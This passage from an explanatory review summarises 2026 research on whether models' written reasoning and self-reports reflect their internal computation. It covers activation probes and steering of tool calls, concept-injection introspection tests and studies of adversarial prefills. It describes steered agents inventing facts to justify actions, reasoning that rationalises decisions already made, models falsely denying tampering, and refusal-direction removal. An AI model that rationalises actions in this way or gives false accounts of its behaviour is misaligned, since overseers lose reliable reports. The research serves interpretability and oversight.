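Written reasoning that omits a hint is incomplete, but it may still have helped produce the answer. For example, a model could work through a question, find two options about equally good, and use the hint, such as a professor's opinion, to choose between them. To find out whether the reasoning affected the answer, researchers have to establish which answer the model would have given before it wrote any reasoning.

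### Decisions made before the first written word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this on an agent's choice of whether to call a tool. They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests from two test sets, When2Call and BFCL. Only some of the requests need one of the available tools.

The researchers recorded each model's activations just before it wrote its first reasoning token. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict from the activations what the model will eventually do:

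P(tool call) = σ(w · x)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights learned from examples, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The probe's score is how often it ranks a case that ended in a tool call above one that did not, so guessing would score 50%. The probe scored above 90% in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 95% in three of them.

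The probe's predictions became less reliable during the first part of the written reasoning but were almost perfect by the end. Its prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model may have changed its choice while writing, or the first prediction may have been wrong.

A probe's high score does not prove that the model had already decided. Some requests in When2Call come with no tools, and a probe could do well on those by detecting that fact. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which reports similar experiments on models' answers, suggests that probes pick up concepts that determine the answer, such as "impossible" in a question about anachronisms, rather than a stored answer. Information like this can make a decision easy to predict before the model has made it.

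Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also changed the activations. They averaged the activations that preceded tool calls, subtracted the average of those that did not, and obtained a direction v. Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations h should make a tool call more likely, and subtracting it should make one less likely:

h′ = h + αv

At the strongest setting, with 100 held-out examples in each condition, this reversed the following shares of the models' decisions.

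| Model | Test set | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

When the researchers instead added a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, no decision changed. The reversals therefore depended on the original direction and did not result from general disruption.

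The written reasoning usually adapted to the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model wrote in its reasoning that it could not play music, and it told the user so. With the direction added, it wrote about the same mismatch but suggested that the user might want the volume set, and it set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered reasoning with the original and agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In the other 5, it had acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

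When the researchers suppressed tool calls by subtracting a vector from the model's activations, the model's reasoning more often ended in a decision not to act. Asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, it had originally called the search tool after five sentences. Under suppression, it wrote almost three times as much, including doubts about whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, and ended by asking the user for more information. The subtracted vector caused this change, but the model did not mention it, and a reader would take its reasoning for caution.

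The experiment provides limited evidence about timing because the researchers calculated the direction from activations before the reasoning but kept applying it while the model wrote. A reversal could therefore have happened during the reasoning and partly because of it. Qwen3-4B's results suggest this. On When2Call, the researchers induced tool calls in 62% of cases when the model wrote out reasoning and in only 29% when it did not. Steering may also work less well in other settings. In a test on one reasoning model in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probes could partly predict the final answer, but steering did little to change it.

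### Problems that need written reasoning

The obvious reply is that written reasoning cannot be mere decoration, because models solve hard problems with it that they fail without it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, provide evidence for this reply and also show where it stops applying. They gave three open-weight models problems in competition mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. They cut each piece of reasoning off after every sentence in turn, forced the model to answer at once, and recorded its confidence p_i after sentence i. They then looked for the sentence with the largest rise:

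Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1)

In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. A single sentence usually took the model from no settled answer to its final one, at a point the researchers call the commitment boundary. This came after 13–23% of the reasoning in Google's Gemma model and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the problems. After it, the models often continued to express doubt and recheck their work, but this rarely affected the answer.

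To test whether the text before the boundary mattered, the team altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and made the model answer from there, it kept its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. The model was evidently using what it had written before the boundary. The later text also had some effect, since changing half of its numbers changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs.

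On many problems, the model also settled on one or more wrong answers before it reached its final one. When it did, its reasoning was more than twice as long as when it went straight to the final answer. Such reasoning is hard to describe as justifying a decision made in advance, because the model adopts an answer, keeps writing and then abandons it.

How much of the reasoning matters seems to depend on both the problem and the model. Scalena and colleagues report that Boppana and colleagues (2026) found less reasoning for show on harder tasks, but in their own study the model family made a bigger difference. Their results show that written reasoning matters on the problems they tested, but they excluded every problem that a model could answer correctly without it, so the results do not show how often an agent meets problems where it helps. Deciding whether to run a delete command is probably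 more like choosing whether to call a tool than like solving competition mathematics, although an agent may need long written reasoning to work out what the command would delete.

### Reading an agent's log

Suppose the PocketOS log contained the sentence "This volume belongs to staging, so deleting it is safe" just before the delete command. The sentence would show that the agent deliberated in writing, but not that the deliberation caused the deletion. The network might have been about to delete the volume anyway and produced a justification first, as Qwen3-4B did with the volume control. The sentence caused the deletion only if the agent would probably have acted differently after writing something else. An engineer who tries to correct the stated mistake by labelling staging volumes more clearly could find that the agent deletes the next one with a different justification.

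A log without any reasoning is equally inconclusive, because a model can reason without writing the steps down. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it immediately answered "Austin". An attribution graph of the model's computation showed that it had first activated features for Texas and then combined them with the request for a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the unwritten intermediate step had helped cause the original answer. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which means the answer came from both a two-step inference and a memorised shortcut. Anthropic's later work on the J-space found more unwritten reasoning of this kind.

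In a medical example, Claude's processing comes closer to weighing alternatives. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked Claude to name one other symptom to check for. Claude answered "visual disturbances" without writing any reasoning first. Its network had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name, and for rival diagnoses such as gallbladder disease. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease better.

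After its original answer, Claude explained that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia. Unlike its account of carrying the 1, which also came afterwards, this explanation named a real cause of the answer. Claude could still have inferred it from the visible symptoms, as any doctor could. But if Claude had said that it picked the symptom without thinking, the activations would have contradicted that report, even though the log would have supported it.

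## Planted thoughts and whether a model notices them

Anthropic's researchers could confirm Claude's explanation about preeclampsia only because they had already traced the computation behind its answer. Researchers have no such trace for most internal states. Concept injection avoids this problem because the experimenter puts a known state into the network, then asks the model about it and compares its report with what was injected.

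### How an injection works

Lindsey first obtained an activation pattern for each concept. For bread, this meant giving Claude the request "Tell me about bread" and recording the activations a at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Lindsey did the same with 100 other words, such as desks and honey, and subtracted their average, which left what was particular to bread:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

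To inject the concept, the software adds a multiple of v to the model's activations at the same layer, as in the experiment that steered tool calls. This multiple, the injection strength, has to be high enough to affect the model but low enough to keep its replies coherent. Lindsey tried 1, 2, 4 and 8, and found that 2 and 4 worked best. The most effective layer in Claude Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the network.

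A researcher first tells the model that they can plant "thoughts" in it and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues throughout the reply.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answers. A reply counts as a success if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, and names the right concept. It must report the thought before it names the concept or at the same time. Otherwise the model could write "bread", see that the word was out of place, and infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

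Trials without an injection measure how often the model claims to detect one anyway. A model that answered yes on every trial would have a perfect detection rate, but its answers would not show whether anything had been injected. The detection rate is therefore meaningful only when compared with the false positive rate.

Lindsey has also used injection to make a model accept words as its own, and Anthropic has used it to change what is in Claude's J-space. The basic experiment tests only whether the model notices an injection.

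Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the publicly released Claude models tested gave a false positive in 100 control trials, so when Opus 4.1 did report an injection, the report was very unlikely to be a chance guess.

Lindsey considered whether the injection just made Claude more likely to talk about bread, with saying yes being the easiest way to do so. In a variant of the prompt, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. Claude detected random patterns less readily than patterns for real concepts. It detected none until they were as large as a concept pattern at strength 8, and then only 9 in 100.

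### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Naming a planted concept is less impressive than noticing that one has been planted, because the planted pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely in whatever the model writes, including an answer about its own thoughts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) uses Morris and Plunkett's term "causal bypassing" for cases like this, in which an intervention produces an accurate-looking report by a route that avoids the internal state the report describes.

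An experiment in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) shows that a model can often name an injected concept without noticing the injection. The experimenters wrote "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for the model and left it to predict only the concept. The injected word was the top prediction for 49 of 101 concepts in the model Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in the model Nemotron.

Causal bypassing is a less convincing explanation of detection, because the pattern for bread contains nothing about injections. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested detection and naming separately in two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama's rates were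 4.3% to 31.7% for detection and 0.7% to 12.9% for naming. Neither model gave a false positive in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial knowledge of the concept, one would expect near misses, such as "toast" for bread. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected.

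The two abilities also responded differently to changes in the experiment. Before the question about injected thoughts, the model normally acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." When Lederman and Mahowald replaced this with the name of the concept, Qwen's rate of naming the concept correctly rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, and its detection rate by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was at later layers. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones tended to come later. This suggests that Qwen first detects that something is unusual, and that the continuing injection sometimes causes it to produce the right word afterwards.

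Pearson-Vogel and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since they could often tell from the late layers of a smaller Qwen model which of nine concepts they had injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that information about the concept can persist in the network without being available to whatever detects the injection. In the smaller model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification, which suggests that both rely on a shared ability. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found no significant correlation in two larger models, so the strength of the link may vary between models.

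### Whether "yes" means that the model noticed

An injection could also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They measured the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO", which was −3.96 without an injection. A strong injection at the first layer raised this difference by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999.

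This result does not settle the matter, even for a small model. In the same study, Hahami and colleagues gave Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one it was, a question that a general tendency to say yes would not help it answer. Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came in later layers.

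In larger models, the evidence for a general bias towards yes is weaker. Lindsey asked Claude 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and injecting thoughts did not make it answer yes more often. Lederman and Mahowald also found little general bias in Qwen, except when the questions resembled the original prompt. At one of the better settings, Qwen claimed in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported injections into another model as often as injections into itself. Its detection rate for its own injections exceeded all these rates only at certain layers, so a high detection rate without such comparisons is not enough to show that a model notices injected thoughts.

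Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested the bias towards answering "yes" more directly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They took pairs of concepts that the model could detect, subtracted one concept's pattern from the other's, and injected first the result and then its opposite. If detection were only a push towards "yes", the opposite pattern would push the model towards "no", and it could detect at most one of the two. The model detected both in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, so a push towards "yes" cannot fully explain detection, though it may contribute.

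### A default "no" that an injection switches off

Macar and colleagues then looked for the computation responsible for detecting injections. Gemma detected about 39% of them at the best setting, with no false positives. The team found a group of features in the later layers, like those used in Anthropic's attribution graphs, that promote the answer "No", and called them gates. A typical gate is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active when an injection pushes the activations far enough in either direction.

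Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers respond to particular kinds of disturbance, and each weakly suppresses the gates. When the injected concept is bread, some of these features relate to food, but others respond to a wide range of concepts. When enough of them are active, they suppress the gates enough that the model can say it notices a planted thought.

The team checked this account by intervening in the network. During an injection, returning the 200 strongest gates to their normal activity cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When nothing was injected, giving the gates the activity they have during an injection made the model report one in up to 25.1% of trials. Interfering with the 200 features that most promoted "Yes" had no meaningful effect. With the gates returned to normal, the model could still name many of the concepts if the researchers supplied the "yes", which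 supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from naming.

The ability to tell injected trials from control trials appeared during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma reported detecting an injection in about 40% of both injected and control trials. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, has published versions from each stage of its training. The version produced by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, could not tell the trials apart. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse.

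When Macar and colleagues repeated this preference training, the detection rate exceeded the false positive rate by 14.4 percentage points, but it fell 13.5 points below the false positive rate when they trained the model only to imitate the better answers. Nobody had trained the model to recognise injections, and the ability still appeared whichever subject area the researchers removed from the preference data. It is still unclear why training on comparisons between answers would produce this ability.

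Post-training can also hide a model's ability to notice planted thoughts. Developers often teach assistants to deny having thoughts or feelings. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests, its detection rate at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. Its false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar effect by reading the intermediate layers of their Qwen model as if they were the last. Around layer 60 of 64, the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, but the final two or three layers reduced it sharply. An AI's statement that it noticed nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing in the network detected the injection.

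### Whether the model detects a change to itself

In Lindsey's experiment, the trials with altered activations were also the only trials on which anything unusual happened. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that the results therefore cannot show whether the model was reporting the altered activations or only that something unusual had happened. They added a third kind of trial, "gaslight", in which the prompt insists that the model is obsessed with a concept such as sushi but its activations are unaltered.

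When the only possible answers were "injected" and "not injected", Gemma 3 27B answered "injected" on 48.5% of the gaslight trials, but on only 10.9% of the trials with a real injection and none of the control trials. Some of the mistakes were hard to avoid because the model could not answer that the prompt was strange, so Singh and colleagues also ran a version that allowed this answer. The table gives the answers of Llama 3.1 70B under one of their two wordings.

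| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When a thought had been injected, Llama reported a manipulated prompt almost as often as an injected thought. Singh and colleagues conclude that such models may detect only that something is irregular. But Llama correctly identified the manipulated prompt in only 27.7% of cases, although the text was fully visible. Some of its failure may therefore come from difficulty with the task rather than a lack of access to its internal states.

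The injections may also have been at the wrong layers to show the ability at its best. Singh and colleagues searched for the most effective layer in each model, and in this comparison the best results came from very early layers. Gemma's 10.9% came from layer 8, but Macar and colleagues got about 39% from the same model at layer 37, which Singh and colleagues did not try. An early injection may also be harder to distinguish from unusual text, because it enters the network close to where the text does.

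Singh and colleagues also make an argument that would apply even with better settings. A simple program could reliably print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large, without representing anything about its own processing. They want evidence of second-order computation, meaning an internal representation of another internal representation. They accept that even a model that passed their test with three answers would not have met this standard. They also do not claim that the models they tested cannot introspect.

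*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspective, and that a report of an anomaly can meet Lindsey's criteria provided the model does more than turn the planted change directly into an answer. The paper traces detection to a small circuit of attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, which recurs in three model families. Macar and colleagues had found no single head that mattered much in Gemma, so the two studies disagree about where detection happens.

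The dispute is partly about how much "introspection" should imply. An anomaly detector is enough to ground a model's report that "something unusual happened", but not its report that "someone changed my activations", because the model may say the same thing about an odd prompt.

### What the network contains and what the model can report

Other tests in the second half of 2026 compared what models said with what researchers could read from their activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had been altered. None had special training for the task. The score was the probability that a run with an alteration would get a stronger "yes" than a run without one, so guessing would give 0.5. The pooled score over more than 78,000 measurements was about 0.5007.

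In two of the models, a probe trained on the activations could still tell whether there had been an intervention, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. A model with special training classified all 200 of its test runs correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, which had no such training, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but expressed less confidence when Ferrara had altered its computation. It scored 0.647 on this measure.

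Ferrara's results show that a model can contain the information without including it in its answer. They do not contradict the earlier results, because the interventions were different and the models were smaller than those in which other researchers found the clearest detection.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) found the same gap for a state more like the panic the Replit agent described. The experimenters injected a pattern associated with pain. It changed the model's behaviour, and they could still detect it in the activations when the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports of pain than the matching controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A model can therefore be in a state that affects its behaviour and still not mention it when asked.

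Tasks like finding the altered sentence may also require less self-knowledge than they seem to. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave versions of OLMo 3 32B from different points in its training nine sentences, one of them altered. Early in training, a probe identified the altered sentence with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were 11.1% accurate, which is chance. Just before post-training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

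Even untrained networks with random weights carried some of this information. A probe found the right sentence in 31.5% of trials after a very strong injection, and in 11.5% without one. The injection leaves an easily detected trace, which a model could learn to report without being able to inspect the rest of its computation. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn against treating success on this task as evidence that a model can explain its own reasoning.

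### When a model says that something felt off

Researchers don't tell an agent at work that someone may inject a thought. Lindsey came closer to this situation by asking Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" With nothing injected, it said yes 20% of the time. With an injection, it said yes 42% of the time, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Macar and colleagues also found more false positives and fewer detections when they asked a similar question without explaining the experiment.

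Lindsey's figures give a rough idea of how much evidence such a statement provides. A "yes" was about 2.1 times as likely with an injection as without one, so it would raise a 50% prior probability of an injection to about 68%. This is much weaker evidence than a "yes" provides when the model knows about the experiment and gives no false positives in 100 trials. The calculation applies only to injections, and nobody has measured the corresponding rates for the disturbances that might arise in an agent's ordinary work.

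The explanation that comes with the statement deserves even less trust. When Lindsey injected random patterns, Claude sometimes noticed them and said they were about things such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern to its answers. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes a related test in which experimenters changed words in a model's answer while the model was writing it. The model rarely mentioned anything odd, and when it did, it attributed it to an innocent cause, such as a typo or a joke.

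Suppose an agent stops before a deletion and writes that something feels off because the volume's name looks wrong. The report that something feels off may reflect a real signal in the network, which is a good reason to pause the task. The explanation about the name is a guess to check against the system. Even if the name is fine, the signal may have been real.

The ability to detect anomalies would do little to support a model's claim that "I acted without thinking." The mechanism found in Gemma responds when activations depart from what is normal in their context. If an agent had learned in training to run a destructive command routinely, its activations might have been entirely normal when it did so.

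## Asking a model whether it meant words it did not choose

An agent that has caused an accident is more likely to say "I didn't mean to do that" than to report a planted thought. That claim is hard to check after a real accident, because the agent's own network produced the command. Researchers can create a case where they know the answer by writing the start of the model's reply themselves. Developers call this text a prefill, and the model continues from it as though the words were its own. If a researcher then asks the model whether it meant those words, the true answer is no.

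### The word that Claude called an accident

Lindsey gave Claude a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and told it to answer immediately with the word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in Claude's answer with a random word and asked in the next turn, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually said it was an accident.

This answer is correct, but it is weak evidence of introspection because Claude could have inferred it from the transcript. A random word looks out of place to anyone who reads the exchange, and the question suggests that the word was an accident.

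Lindsey therefore repeated the test but injected the concept of the odd word while Claude read the sentence, before the word appeared. The visible text was unchanged, yet Claude called the word an accident less often. In one example, it said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind, then backed away from the reason because it was so strange. In another, the made-up reason was plausible enough for Claude to state it confidently.

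Johansson and Hall's participants also explained choices they had not made. But most of them didn't notice that the photographs had been switched, even though nobody had interfered with their brains, whereas Claude usually denied meaning the word unless Lindsey had altered its activations.

Lindsey measured the effect on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with another Claude model judging whether each reply claimed the word or disowned it. The replies stopped after 20 tokens, so the score mostly reflects Claude's first answer and not any later change of mind. Two control conditions tested simpler explanations:

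- Any injection might disturb Claude enough to change its answer. Lindsey therefore also injected the pattern for a random other word, and counted an effect only if the matching pattern reduced apologies further.
- The pattern for "bread" might make the word seem more fitting at the moment Claude answers. But when Lindsey injected it after the prefilled word, while Claude read the question about whether it had meant it, apologies did not fall in the same way.

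Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops in apologies, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. Lindsey took each model's best result from many combinations of layer and strength, so some of the smallest drops may be due to chance.

### What Claude compares the word with

A model could decide whether it meant a word by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said. It could also use the prediction it made just before the word appeared, part of which remains in the cached keys and values. Lindsey thinks that Opus 4 and 4.1 use such stored predictions, and suggests that certain attention heads compare them with the word that appeared. *From Simulation to Enaction* examines a related hypothesis, that a model computes how surprising each token is given its earlier predictions.

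The experiment shows that Claude did not rely only on the visible words, because these did not change. It is less clear that Claude remembered an intention. Lindsey had added the pattern to the activations for the sentence itself, so if Claude went back to the sentence to work out which word it suggested, it would have found bread in the altered activations. It could then have accepted "bread" without consulting any record of what it had been about to say. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between these two accounts.

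The effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the pattern slightly more than halfway through the network. Injecting it at the later layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no such effect. The two abilities therefore probably depend on different mechanisms, and a model's success at detecting injected thoughts is weak evidence about whether it can tell which words it meant.

The check can give a wrong result if the stored state has been altered. Lindsey altered it by injecting the concept of bread into Claude's earlier activations. Claude's answer was based on those activations, but it was wrong about where the word had come from.

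Nobody tampers with an agent's activations during ordinary work. Even so, passing the check would show only that an action fits what the network was already disposed to do. A habitual delete command would pass as easily as a carefully considered one, so "I meant to do that" does not imply deliberation. A command that had only a 3% chance of being sampled, but was sampled anyway, might fail the check, and "I didn't mean to" could then be informative. Lindsey's experiment did not test this case because the experimenter supplied the unlikely words instead of sampling them from the model.

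### Harmful replies that models claim as their own

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked Lindsey's question about entire replies to harmful requests, a harder case than a single odd word. They tested ten open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,085 requests from four safety benchmarks.

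Each model answered every request twice. In the control condition it replied naturally, which usually meant refusing. In the other condition it had to continue from a prefill that began to comply. The researchers then asked whether it had meant to say that, and a trained classifier sorted the answers into those that claimed the reply as intended and those that disowned it. They define the recognition gap as the difference between two rates:

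recognition gap = P(claims reply | natural reply) − P(claims reply | prefilled reply)

A model that claimed all its natural replies and none of the prefilled ones would have a gap of 100 percentage points. Without the subtraction, a model that disowned every reply would appear to recognise every prefill. The main results cover only the requests where the prefill changed whether the reply was safe.

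| Model | Natural replies claimed | Prefilled replies claimed | Recognition gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% | 6.6% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14.2% | 5.9% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 55.2% | 13.0% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.0% | 50.4% | 33.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |
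| Gemma 3 12B | 41.2% | 27.3% | 14.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1% | 28.0% | 17.1 |

On average, the models claimed 25.3% of the prefilled replies, with Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B accounting for about half of that figure. The models also disowned many replies that were entirely their own, claiming only 48% of natural replies on average. Llama 3.2 3B often rejected prefilled replies, but it also disowned 85.5% of its natural ones.

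How strongly "I didn't mean to say that" indicates a prefilled reply therefore varies greatly between models. Qwen3 14B disavowed 87.3% of prefilled replies and 13.2% of natural ones, so a disavowal was about 6.6 times as likely after a prefill. If a reader initially thought there was a 50% chance that a reply was prefilled, a disavowal from Qwen3 14B would raise that to about 87%. The same statement from Llama 3.3 70B would raise it only to about 51%.

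The 25.3% is harder to interpret because the prefill supplied only the beginning of each harmful reply and the model wrote what followed. A model that says it meant the reply is wrong about the opening but may be right about the rest. Lindsey's experiment avoids this problem because the whole reply was a single prefilled word.

The classifier also counted some ambiguous answers as claims. When Nguyen and colleagues sorted the claims by type, 62.5% of Qwen's restated its ethical principles. One such answer included "I do not create or generate explicit or inappropriate content", which sounds more like a denial. Plain statements that the reply was intentional made up 10.6% of Qwen's claims, 3.3% of Llama's and none of Gemma's. The classifier agreed reasonably well with human annotators, but the models did not always answer the question with a clear yes or no.

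### When a disavowal is a judgement on the text

Nguyen and colleagues sorted 6,767 of the models' explanations for disowning prefilled replies into categories, which suggest where many of the disavowals came from. Llama most often cited its rules or ethical guidelines (51.1%). Gemma most often blamed a failure of its safety measures (53.1%). Qwen most often said it had not intended the reply, without giving a more specific reason (53.6%), or described the reply as hypothetical (23.7%). Each model family blamed a factual error, a quirk of training or a misunderstanding of the request in fewer than 8% of its answers.

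A model can give most of these reasons after reading the reply and judging it unacceptable, without knowing anything about its activations at the time. Some of the explanations are also false in a way that resembles the agents' confessions. Gemma 3 4B called one prefilled reply an accident and explained, "My programming sometimes defaults to providing information". Someone else had written the opening words that led to the reply, though the explanation sounds as if the model knew its own weaknesses.

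To test whether the models were responding to harm or to the presence of foreign text, the researchers replaced the harmful prefills with harmless ones of the same length, taken from the model's own answers to unrelated questions. Across all the requests, Qwen3 14B claimed 84.1% of the replies with a harmless prefill, compared with 83.9% of its natural replies and 42.1% of those with a harmful prefill. This model seems to have disowned replies mainly because they were harmful, rather than because they contained foreign text.

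Gemma 3 27B behaved differently, claiming to have meant 48.5% of its natural replies, 35.4% of those with a harmful prefill and 14.2% of those with a harmless one. Harm cannot explain this pattern. But a passage about photosynthesis is a strange response to a harmful request, so Gemma may have detected that the text was off topic, which would not require any memory of an intention either.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the refusal direction, an activation pattern that earlier research had found distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and helps to make a model refuse. They edited the weights of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters so that the networks could no longer write this pattern into their activations. The recognition gap fell to within 6 points of zero in all six models, including a drop of 73.9 points in Qwen3 14B. Accuracy on a test of general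 knowledge changed by at most 2.1 points, so the edit had not broken the models.

The refusal direction does not fully explain the gap, because removing random directions also narrowed it in several models. In Qwen3 14B, removing random directions had about as much effect as removing the refusal direction. The difference between the two was clearest in Gemma 3 27B, where the gap on the full set of requests was 13.1 points originally, 2.4 after removing the refusal direction, and 17.6 on average after removing a random one.

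When Macar and colleagues removed a refusal pattern from the same Gemma model, it reported injected thoughts far more often. Refusal training seems to make a model less likely to report injected thoughts, but it also seems to be much of the reason a model disowns harmful text. This is another reason to treat reporting injected thoughts and disowning text as separate abilities.

An agent's "I didn't mean to delete that" could come from the same kind of judgement. By the time a user asks, the conversation usually shows that the deletion broke a rule or caused damage. A model that disowns bad outcomes would disown this one whether or not its network had been strongly disposed to delete. The statement may still be useful, because it shows that the model classifies the action as a mistake.

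### Accident or tampering

The explanation a model gives depends on how the question is worded. In a separate run, Nguyen and colleagues asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" The true answer was yes for the prefilled replies, but Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B answered no almost 100% of the time, for prefilled and natural replies alike. When the question instead offered an accident as the explanation, Qwen3 14B disowned 87.3% of the replies to requests where the prefill had changed its behaviour.

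Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were somewhat more responsive. Across all requests, Llama denied any tampering in 97.5% of its natural replies and 83.4% of the prefilled ones. Gemma's rates were 88.3% and 70.9%. Both models were still wrong about most of the prefilled replies.

The assistant's personality can also affect how many replies a model claims. The researchers told the models to act as a gullible, insecure assistant that doubts its own judgement, without mentioning authorship or tampering. Llama 3.1 8B then claimed only about 8% of its replies, whether prefilled or natural, compared with 56.2% of its natural replies without that instruction. The role came from an explicit instruction rather than an angry user, but the experiment shows that a role like the one Goedecke described can lead a model to disown almost everything it writes. The Qwen models kept denying tampering even in this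 role.

The question "Was that an accident?" suggests an explanation, which an agent may accept because of the wording or its current role. Asking the same model about other possible causes, in separate copies of the conversation, would show how much its answer depends on the question.

### Training models to give the right answer

Nguyen and colleagues tried to improve the models' answers with three training methods: imitation of correct answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They trained on three of the benchmarks and tested on the fourth.

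All three methods widened the recognition gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap rose from 20.7 points to between 63.0 and 67.0. Most of this improvement came from the model claiming more of its own natural replies, for which the claim rate rose from 39.9% to between 71.1% and 79.5%. The claim rate for prefilled replies fell from 19.2% to between 4.1% and 16.4%.

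The improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding gap for that question shrank from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3. The model seems to have learned how to answer one of the questions rather than how to recognise foreign text in general, which should have helped it on both.

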